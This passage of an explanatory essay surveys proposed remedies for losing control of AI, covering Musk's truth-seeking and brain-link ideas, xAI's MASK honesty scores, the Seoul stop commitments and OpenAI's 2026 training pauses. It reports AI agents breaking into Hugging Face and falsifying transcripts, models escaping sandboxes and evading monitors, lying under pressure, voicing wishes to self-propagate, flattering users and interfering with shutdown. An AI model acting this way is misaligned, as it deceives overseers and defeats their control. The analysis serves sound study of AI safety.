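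Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun compares the risk to that of aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation made safe. Byrnes replies that the order of the work matters, because if researchers finish the planner and the world model first, they could learn to build powerful machines that are indifferent to people before they learn to build ones that care about them. A comment in *Debate between Yann Le Cunn, Stuart Russell and more* suggests that the two sides misunderstand each other because each knows how difficult its own part is but says "just" about the other's, as if it were easy. LeCun thinks human-level AI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, so he does not yet consider the guardrails urgent.

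If he is right about the breakthroughs, there may be time to work on the cost. But his remedy would do nothing for the agents companies already use, which are built on language models.

### From open Llama to closed Muse Spark

Zuckerberg never promised to release every model openly, and in April 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop doing so if a model's capabilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. His open letter that July was much more favourable to open release. A year later, in a letter about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably (VentureBeat, *Mark Zuckerberg says developing superintelligence is now in sight*, 2025). He also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which SiliconANGLE (2025) contrasts with his 2024 position.

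Zuckerberg's 2024 argument implies that more people should examine a model if it is more dangerous, while his 2025 letter gives danger as a reason to let fewer people have it. Wider access can be sensible if the main worry is a hidden fault, and narrower access if it is a hostile user, but Zuckerberg did not say which worry had grown.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta, and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. According to a news story in Jewish World Review, Meta had turned to models it could keep proprietary and charge for after Llama underwhelmed Silicon Valley, so safety may not have been the main reason for withholding the weights.

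Meta's policy shifted again on 10 August 2026, when the company published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model trained on the outputs of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta said it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them.

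This addresses a real weakness. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies of twelve companies and found it unclear who has the final say on drastic steps such as pausing development. They also called the companies' measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped". But Zuckerberg controls Meta, as his essay acknowledges, and as controlling shareholder he can replace directors who disagree with him. Meta's review also covers releases rather than training.

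### Many AI systems that check one another

Zuckerberg still praises open source in the August essay, but his main argument about control is new. He thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things. He would give each person an agent aligned with their own goals, and the agents would compete and check one another as people and institutions do. In his view, the most dangerous course is for a laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

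This could work against one system that seizes power while the others remain loyal to their users, but only if the systems fail separately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated instead of checking one another. However, they all ran on one company's models, and Zuckerberg wants several companies whose models have different values, which should make a shared failure less likely. Having several companies would not help if they all trained the same fault into their models.

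He also argues that billions of people will use personal agents only if they can trust them, so widespread use would mean that the problem of aligning agents with individuals' interests had been solved. But people can trust an agent that isn't trustworthy. Users gave good ratings to the flattery that made GPT-4o worse, and a deceptive agent might be very popular.

His hardest case is recursive self-improvement. A company that does not let its AI improve itself will fall behind, he writes, but a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of power and come to outweigh everyone else. He proposes spending some computing power on self-improvement and the "significant majority" on people's own goals. At his figure of 100, that may not be enough. If a tenth of the computing power goes to the self-improving system and it alone gets the gain, it has 0.1 × 100 = 10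 units of effective computing power against 0.9 for everyone else, or about 92% of the total. If the people's agents get the same improvements, they keep their 90%. The balance therefore depends much more on how quickly the gains spread than on how companies divide their computing power.

In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) report that Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something so much more capable. Aguirre wants governments to arrange a pause. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that shared access to AI helps people defend their systems against hacking, but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

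### Zuckerberg on slowing down

Zuckerberg warned in his essay that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models pull ahead. But he allowed that if American companies led by more than a few months, taking longer to reduce new risks might be safer.

When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September, Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, as ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports. He implied that the industry did not need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The delay is some evidence that Meta will give up some speed for safety. It is also hard to reconcile with his warning about a single month, unless the danger of falling behind is smaller than the essay claims. And a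 company that delays on its own decides for itself when the problem is fixed, while its rivals can carry on.

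## Elon Musk's remedies: truth-seeking AI and merging with machines

Elon Musk would give an AI system one main aim, understanding the universe, and expects it to spare humanity as a result. He separately proposes connecting human brains to computers so that AI does not leave people behind. Musk also backed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, but these two ideas are older and more his own.

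### The argument from curiosity

In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would start "TruthGPT", an AI that seeks the truth as far as possible. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he said such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". When he launched xAI that July, he said that humanity is probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together. He thought a maximally curious AI was "going to be pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

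Musk has kept to this idea. In July 2026 he called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can build an AI whose main aim is to understand the universe.
2. Such an AI will find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.
3. It will preserve what it finds interesting.
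4. Therefore it will not wipe out humanity.

The conclusion is only that people survive. If an AI kept humanity alive but ignored its instructions, that would still be a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it.

The first premise combines truth-seeking with curiosity. In the launch talk, which Readwise transcribes, Musk described truth-seeking as reducing the error between what you think is true and what is true. That definition concerns beliefs, and accurate beliefs do not determine goals. A pharmacist and a poisoner may agree on which dose is fatal. Curiosity is a goal, so the argument depends mostly on it. But developers would have to instil curiosity by rewarding a proxy for it, and the AI might learn a different goal, as the coin agent did.

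The second premise compares people with lifeless rocks, but a superintelligence would also compare them with other uses of the Earth. If it learned 100 units of new knowledge from humanity in the first year and half as much in each later year, it would never learn more than 200 units. If it cleared the planet to make room for scientific instruments that yielded 5 units a year, they would match that total after 40 years, and it could study people for a while before clearing. Musk could reply that people keep changing, so they might never become boring, and that the AI could build its instruments on Mars. Those replies are reasonable, but they are guesses about what a machine nobody has built would prefer and how easily it could build on Mars.

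Another problem with the third premise is that an AI could be interested in people without caring about their welfare. A virologist may be fascinated by a virus and still keep it in a freezer. A curious AI might need only a few thousand people to satisfy its curiosity, or it might start a war to see what happens. Dazed (2023) objects that humanity is very curious about nature and has still wiped out entire species. But people mostly destroy forests for land and timber, so this example shows that other aims can outweigh curiosity, whereas Musk wants an AI in which no other aim is stronger than curiosity.

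### A stronger case for honesty

The curiosity Musk proposes would offer some protection. Unlike an AI built only to make as many paper clips as possible, a curious AI would have a reason to avoid destroying things for good, because it could not study living members of a species once that species was extinct.

A better argument for truthful AI does not require a superintelligence to like people. If a system truthfully reports what it has done and what it intends to do, people can discover that it has the wrong goal and correct it while they still can. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified parts of some transcripts. Honest agents with the same goals might have attacked anyway, but they would have been easier to catch.

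Musk often cites the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills astronauts after its makers order it to hide the purpose of their mission. He concludes that people should not force AI to lie. Some evidence supports this, because training a model to deceive in one narrow task can affect its behaviour much more widely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. It then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, did not behave this way.

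But an AI can seek the truth without telling it, as a spy does. Human control depends on whether a model tells the truth when it has a reason to lie.

### xAI's honesty test and its threshold

xAI chose a benchmark called MASK that asks roughly this question. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company describes three steps. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it an incentive to lie, for example by telling it to act as the publicist for a failing product. They ask about the same facts separately, without the pressure, to find out what the model believes. Then they compare the answers. The score is

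P(lie) = (questions on which the model contradicts its own consistent belief) / (all questions)

In February 2025 xAI published a draft Risk Management Framework, its version of a frontier safety framework. The draft gave "less than 50% lying on MASK" as an example threshold. It also proposed to measure whether a model values power, wants to propagate systems like itself, or resists changes to its values. xAI planned to update the draft within three months.

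The update took six months. In August 2025 xAI made the MASK threshold a condition for deployment but dropped the measures of power-seeking and resistance to change. It also weakened its wording on shutting down a dangerous system. xAI kept the threshold in December 2025, when it rewrote the framework to comply with a new Californian law. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI names no honesty benchmark and sets no numerical threshold for loss of control. It promises training against deception, monitoring, and tests of agents in sandboxes.

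The threshold was generous, since a model could lie on almost half the questions and still pass. Grok 4 lied on 43%. Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, lied on 71.9%, but xAI set the threshold aside and released it in August 2025. The company argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the rule had no exception for either reason. The second argument is also weak because coding agents can change files and run programs, and people need honest reports of what they have done.

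A low score can be misleading too. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It has no consistent belief on 300, dodges 250, tells the truth on 200 and lies on 250. Its score is 25%, well within the limit, but it lies on 56% of the 450 questions where it has a consistent belief and does not dodge.

MASK also does not measure whether a model's beliefs are true. It would count a model as honest if the model believed the Earth was flat and said so under pressure. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and that a mission to understand the universe does not promote safety. The criticism of the benchmark goes a little too far, because concealment is a large part of what makes a misaligned system dangerous. But lying when prompted to is different from lying to protect a hidden goal, and a model with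 a hidden goal might pass by being honest whenever it recognised a test.

Grok 4.20 scored 27% in April 2026. xAI thinks this improvement over Grok 4 may come from better instruction-following. If so, the score partly measures how well the model follows xAI's instruction not to deceive users. According to the same model card, Grok 4.20 had become more vulnerable to oper

instructions that encourage misuse.

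Later dishonesty scores are much lower, but the test has changed. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a rate of 0.67% on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The correction is sensible, but it means nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27% reflects greater honesty. The company treats the result as an indicator for release but sets no pass mark. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a higher rate of 1.90%. It also omits a test of whether Grok favours one side of contentious issues, on which Grok 4.5 had shown bias 20.4% of the time.

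In an audit of Grok 4.20, testers asked the model what it would do without any duties or constraints. It expressed desires to explore the universe, modify itself, become more intelligent and propagate itself. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model would do. Still, the result is relevant to Musk's theory because curiosity appeared alongside the desires for self-propagation and greater capability that make people worry about control, as instrumental convergence would predict.

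### Grok in May and July 2025

Two failures by Grok on X, Musk's social network, tested whether a stated aim of truth-seeking determines how a model behaves. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

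On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. It said the update was separate from the underlying model and had been active for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending politically correct people. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

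Willison suspected other lines in the prompt, which told Grok to look for sources representing all sides, to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. These lines were apparently meant to make Grok seek the truth. Willison later added an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that the prompt alone could explain the episode because similar prompts do not push other models into racism. If Bicking is right, Grok's training also contributed.

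Grok 4, which xAI released the next day, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to ask for independent analysis.

xAI corrected both failures quickly, but in each case Grok's instructions or surroundings had led it away from the truth. Musk's theory works only if the aim of seeking truth is strong enough to resist such influences. That would make control harder, because a model that refuses its developer's instructions whenever they conflict with its own conclusions is harder to correct. xAI trains Grok to obey a hierarchy of instructions, which is reasonable, but whoever writes those instructions can then override the search for truth.

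### Criticism of xAI's safety work

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although other large developers usually publish one. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who led the audit of a model with a hidden objective, called this "reckless", as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible. Both worked for competitors, though Marks acknowledged that the other companies' practices had faults as well.

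Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the release. The company may well have run the tests, but nobody outside it could examine them when the public began using the model.

In February 2026 The Verge quoted a former employee who called safety "a dead org" at xAI. Another said Musk was trying to make the model more "unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship. Musk answered that safety is everyone's job at the company, and that a separate department would have no power and would only reassure outsiders. Some engineering firms do work that way, but someone still needs the authority to stop a release. The case of Grok Code Fast 1 suggests that xAI's own threshold did not provide that authority.

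New Mexico has since alleged that xAI ignored staff warnings about Grok producing sexual images of real children, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The allegation is unproven. It concerns misuse, but also whether employees' warnings could change what the company did.

xAI is not the only company with a vague framework. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve they assessed a median score of 18%, and even the best, Anthropic's, got 34%. They also found that companies rarely define how much risk they will accept in measurable terms. xAI's threshold was at least specific enough for outsiders to see when the company broke it, which they can't do with the version of June 2026.

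### Merging with machines

Musk's other remedy, merging people with machines, responds to his fear that even a friendly AI would leave people behind. At a summit in Dubai in 2017, he said that a fast link between brain and computer might create a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence, and perhaps solve the control problem. Two years later, at a presentation by his brain-implant company Neuralink, he said such a link would let people "go along for the ride".

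Musk thinks the obstacle to merging with machines is bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry each second. Bandwidth is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. He said in Dubai that computers can communicate at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about 10. In 2024 he told Lex Fridman that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a whole day, and that to a fast AI, talking to a human would be like talking to a tree.

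His figure for typing agrees well with published estimates. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister consider a typist who writes 120 words a minute, or 10 characters per second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated about 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages. Their figure is higher partly because they predicted each syllable only from the one before it, whereas a listener can use the whole conversation to predict the next syllable more accurately.

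Neuralink measures its implant by how fast a person can move a cursor to the correct square on a grid. The usual formula for such tests is

Bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct − wrong selections) / seconds

where *N* is the number of squares. With 1,025 squares, each correct selection is worth 10 bits, so someone who makes 48 correct selections a minute and no mistakes scores 8 bits per second.

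| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech | about 39 |
| Fast typing | about 10 |
| Neuralink engineers using a mouse | about 10 |
| Neuralink's first user, first research session | 4.6 |
| The same user, later in 2024 | 8.0 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because choosing squares and producing sentences are different tasks. The gain was enormous for Noland Arbaugh, the first user, who is paralysed below the shoulders, but it brought him close to, not past, the speed of an ordinary mouse.

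Better implants will probably be faster. Zheng and Meister doubt that this will help much, because they believe the limit is the speed of human thought. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. Other neuroscientists object that this figure leaves out the rapid unconscious control of movement. But even if implants reached 1,000 bits per second, the computer in Musk's comparison would still be a billion times faster.

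Control also depends less on bandwidth than Musk assumes. An order to stop can be a single bit. When OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the alert of 27 June 2026, they could have stopped the agents with a few keystrokes. But they did not understand what the agents might do next, and a faster connection to a computer would not have helped.

A fast link could weaken human control if it ran in both directions, because a system that can write to someone's brain can influence that person more directly than any chatbot can. In the best version of Musk's idea, implants would have to do more than speed up communication. They would have to improve people's memory and judgement so that they could understand what the AI was doing. Neuralink's cursor tests provide no evidence that implants can do this. And if the artificial part of a merged mind did most of the thinking, someone would still have to align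 it.

Altman reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point in his 2017 essay *The Merge*, which called a merger probably the best-case scenario. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team whose members care about one another. He agreed with Musk that humanity might otherwise fade away after creating digital intelligence. He thought the merger had already begun, with phones that tell people what to do, and that it might not need electrodes, since people could become close friends with a chatbot. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman co-founded.

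Connecting humans to AI cannot make them care about one another, as the members of Altman's proposed team would. The flattering version of GPT-4o was good at seeming like a friend, but it encouraged some of its users' worst ideas.

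## Promises to stop: the Seoul commitments and the "kill switch"

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul run jointly by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies promised to abandon a model in the extreme case. A company could use this remedy if it found that it could not align a model, understand it or trust what it writes. The company would not need to solve alignment, but it would have to notice in time that it hadn't, and then give up a model on which it had already spent a great deal.

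### What the companies signed

The signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each had until the next AI summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a safety framework for severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, committed each company to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one.

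The paragraph on that last point ends with the promise to stop. In the extreme, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations that keep the risks below the thresholds.

Nearly every part of that sentence depends on the company's own judgement. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has reached one and whether its safeguards are good enough. Tests can miss rare failures, and the company decides when it has tested enough. The word "cannot" is also open to interpretation, since a company without an adequate safeguard may sincerely believe that it will soon build one.

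The companies also kept the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty.

The commitments were still worth having because companies from China and the United Arab Emirates signed the same text as their American rivals, and outsiders could now hold each signatory to a written promise. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that regulation would have to accompany it. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was glad that so many companies had agreed to set red lines.

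### How the promise became a "kill switch"

Sloan (2024), covering the summit for Fortune in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*, explained that the "so-called kill switch" was a policy of halting development past certain thresholds. He noted that the agreement neither defined those thresholds nor had legal force. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* reports that companies "will have to hit the kill switch" and stop developing or deploying models whose risks they can't reduce. Both articles describe the promise fairly, but someone who remembers only the metaphor will imagine a device, which the companies did not promise to build.

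A carmaker can cancel a design, keep a finished car off the market or recall the cars it has sold, and each of these is different from braking a moving car. People often confuse the equivalent measures for AI, although they work at different times and fail for different reasons.

A promise not to build a model takes effect earliest, before there is a model that could escape. It is also the hardest to keep, because the company has to act on a forecast of what the model could do.

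A promise not to release a model protects the public from the product, but the company can still run the model on its own computers. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so it would have kept such a promise throughout the attack.

Withdrawing a released model works only while the company controls every copy. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within days. When Altman postponed the release of an open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests, one reason he gave was that nobody can recall weights once they are out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek version of a TechCrunch story.

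A technical shutdown stops copies that are already running. OpenAI did this on 20 July 2026 by shutting down the container service it uses for training, as Gear Live (2026) reports. It later deactivated the unnamed prototype, according to Fortune (2026). The July shutdown came a week after the break-in ended, because OpenAI did not know until then that its agents were responsible.

### Which companies published a policy

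Four more companies joined after Seoul, making twenty. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies. They came from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung appear on neither list. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

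METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI have no conditions for halting development in their policies, although all four had promised in Seoul to stop development in the extreme case. Amazon, for example, promises not to deploy a model above its thresholds without adequate safeguards, but its policy leaves it free to keep training one.

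Even a firm commitment to stop does not cover risks that the policy leaves out. In the versions METR reviewed, Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and G42's covered biological threats and hacking. Under either policy, a model would not reach a threshold just by hiding its actions from staff. OpenAI and Anthropic came closer by tracking whether a model could automate AI research. Google DeepMind included levels for misalignment but called them exploratory, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it did not say how much of this risk it would accept.

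### How firm the stop clauses are

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve policies on 65 criteria, one of which is a clear policy of putting development on hold until the necessary controls are in place. They used a scale with seven steps:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The policy does not mention the point |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges the point |
| 25% | It gives limited information |
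| 50% | It gives decent information but leaves important gaps |
| 75% | It gives substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | It is excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had the highest score on halting development, 50%, and the other eight companies got 25% or less. The researchers graded what each company wrote, not how likely it was to stop, and a company might behave better or worse than its policy. They also marked down discretionary wording, so "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

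Each of the four leading policies had a different gap. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its Critical level but did not say when it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, so a model that matched a dangerous rival might not count. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks were unjustifiable. METR did not count this as a condition for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues gave it the joint top score. Their disagreement shows how much such gradings depend on judgement.

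Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force at the time, had the most detailed sequence of steps. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company had, the chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, Anthropic would replace the model in public use with a less capable one. If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would delete them and pause the training of any model at least as capable. Stelling and colleagues still found the wording on deployment weak, because Anthropic at first promised only to "act promptly" to reduce the risk to acceptable levels.

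A more basic problem is that none of the companies says how likely a disaster would have to be for the company to stop. OpenAI counts a disaster as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but, as Stelling and colleagues note, it does not make clear what probability of one it would accept. A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills 5,000 people corresponds to 0.005 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-hundred chance to 50. Two managers could therefore accept risks that differ by a factor of 10,000 and both claim to be following the policy.

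Stelling and colleagues compared the companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. They think low scores may be natural for such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on more than their written policies, using 33 indicators in six domains. In the July 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for its planning on existential safety, the domain that includes loss of control.

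### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

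Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar provision. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival had already passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Stelling and colleagues object that such clauses tie safety to whatever the industry is doing. If every company has one, a single careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

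The reasoning behind these clauses works much better for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from a second. But if the danger comes from the model itself, each new model adds another chance of losing control. Suppose ten companies each build a system with an independent 1% chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The tenth company adds 0.9 percentage points, nearly as much as the first.

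Anthropic went further in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. It had previously pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

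This argument is serious, because a company that stops alone removes its own contribution to the danger but also loses money, staff and influence over how its rivals behave. However, a promise that depends on having a significant lead applies mainly when it is easy to keep. It does not cover a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Critics could also fairly question the value of the original pledge if Anthropic could withdraw it before it ever had to pause.

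Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*, but within six months OpenAI had paused part of its training while its rivals carried on.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI has disclosed the most. These are its main stops of 2026:

| What OpenAI stopped | Start | Length | Trigger | Did a published threshold cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | 20 July | Varied by task | The Hugging Face break-in | No |
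| Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | 7 August | Some still paused on 18 August | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After the break-in | Two weeks | The break-in and Astra's test results | In part |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | After the break-in | Until 28 August | The break-in and Astra's test results | In part |
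| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | No |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September | Open-ended | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | None named |

The stop of 7 August is the best evidence that a published threshold can work. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule this out for Astra. It did not wait for proof before publishing this finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as requiring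 the slower development.

The same case shows how much discretion the wording leaves. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI specified new controls at once, paused the activities that did not yet meet them, and continued the rest. That is defensible, since work inside a secure environment may make the model safer, but it falls well short of not developing the model at all. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

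OpenAI had used the intervening weeks to test whether Astra would repeat the behaviour seen in the Hugging Face incident. Its researchers took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though a model that recognised the trap would also have left the targets alone.

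The two-week pause is harder to attribute, because OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's results. Altman wrote on X that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" its safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He was describing a judgement by management. It was a good one in this case, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the framework or insisted on it.

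The September pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited access to the internet, not because a model had crossed a published threshold. The reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also the model's behavior, as Reuters described in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The companies' thresholds mostly measure what models can do rather than what they tend to do, but in 2026 OpenAI stopped at least as often because of its models' behavior as because of their capabilities.

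OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure, so the losses are hard to measure. It moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so the pause delayed other research more. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice for the company than the pauses, because customers were due to get the model within weeks.

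On 14 August Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary with the safeguards it described. Four days later OpenAI announced its pause, and Axios called this a script flip because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two companies' actions therefore differed less than their public descriptions of them.

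Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the company's pause was a positive sign. She argued that pacing means giving the laboratories enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

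### How the September pause ended

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident itself to 2 September, which may be a mistake for 20 September.

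Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and barred frontier training from internet access. It reported that agents had no remaining route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a more difficult route that a persistent agent could find.

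Outsiders had little chance to check the decision. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes.

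The Seoul commitments give little guidance on when a company that has stopped should start again. It may proceed once it assesses that the remaining risks are below its thresholds. But after an incident that the thresholds didn't anticipate, none of them apply, so the company has to devise a test for restarting while its most expensive computers stand idle. Eleven days may have been enough to fix the flaws that OpenAI's agents found, but it is a short time to change the models' tendency to look for new ones.

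### What an off-switch requires

Nadella and Smith have both called for AI to have an emergency brake. Smith also used the term "kill switches", and Nadella wants companies to build systems with "actions we can always contain", according to Business Today. Both are asking for a device that the Seoul signatories never promised. California's bill SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have legally required the ability to shut a model down.

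A kill switch is simple for a model in one data centre, because the operator can end the program or cut the power. It is harder when copies run in many places, because someone must know where every copy is and have authority over each machine, including those that belong to cloud companies and customers. The order to stop must reach every copy, and no copy should be able to block it or warn the others. In staged experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

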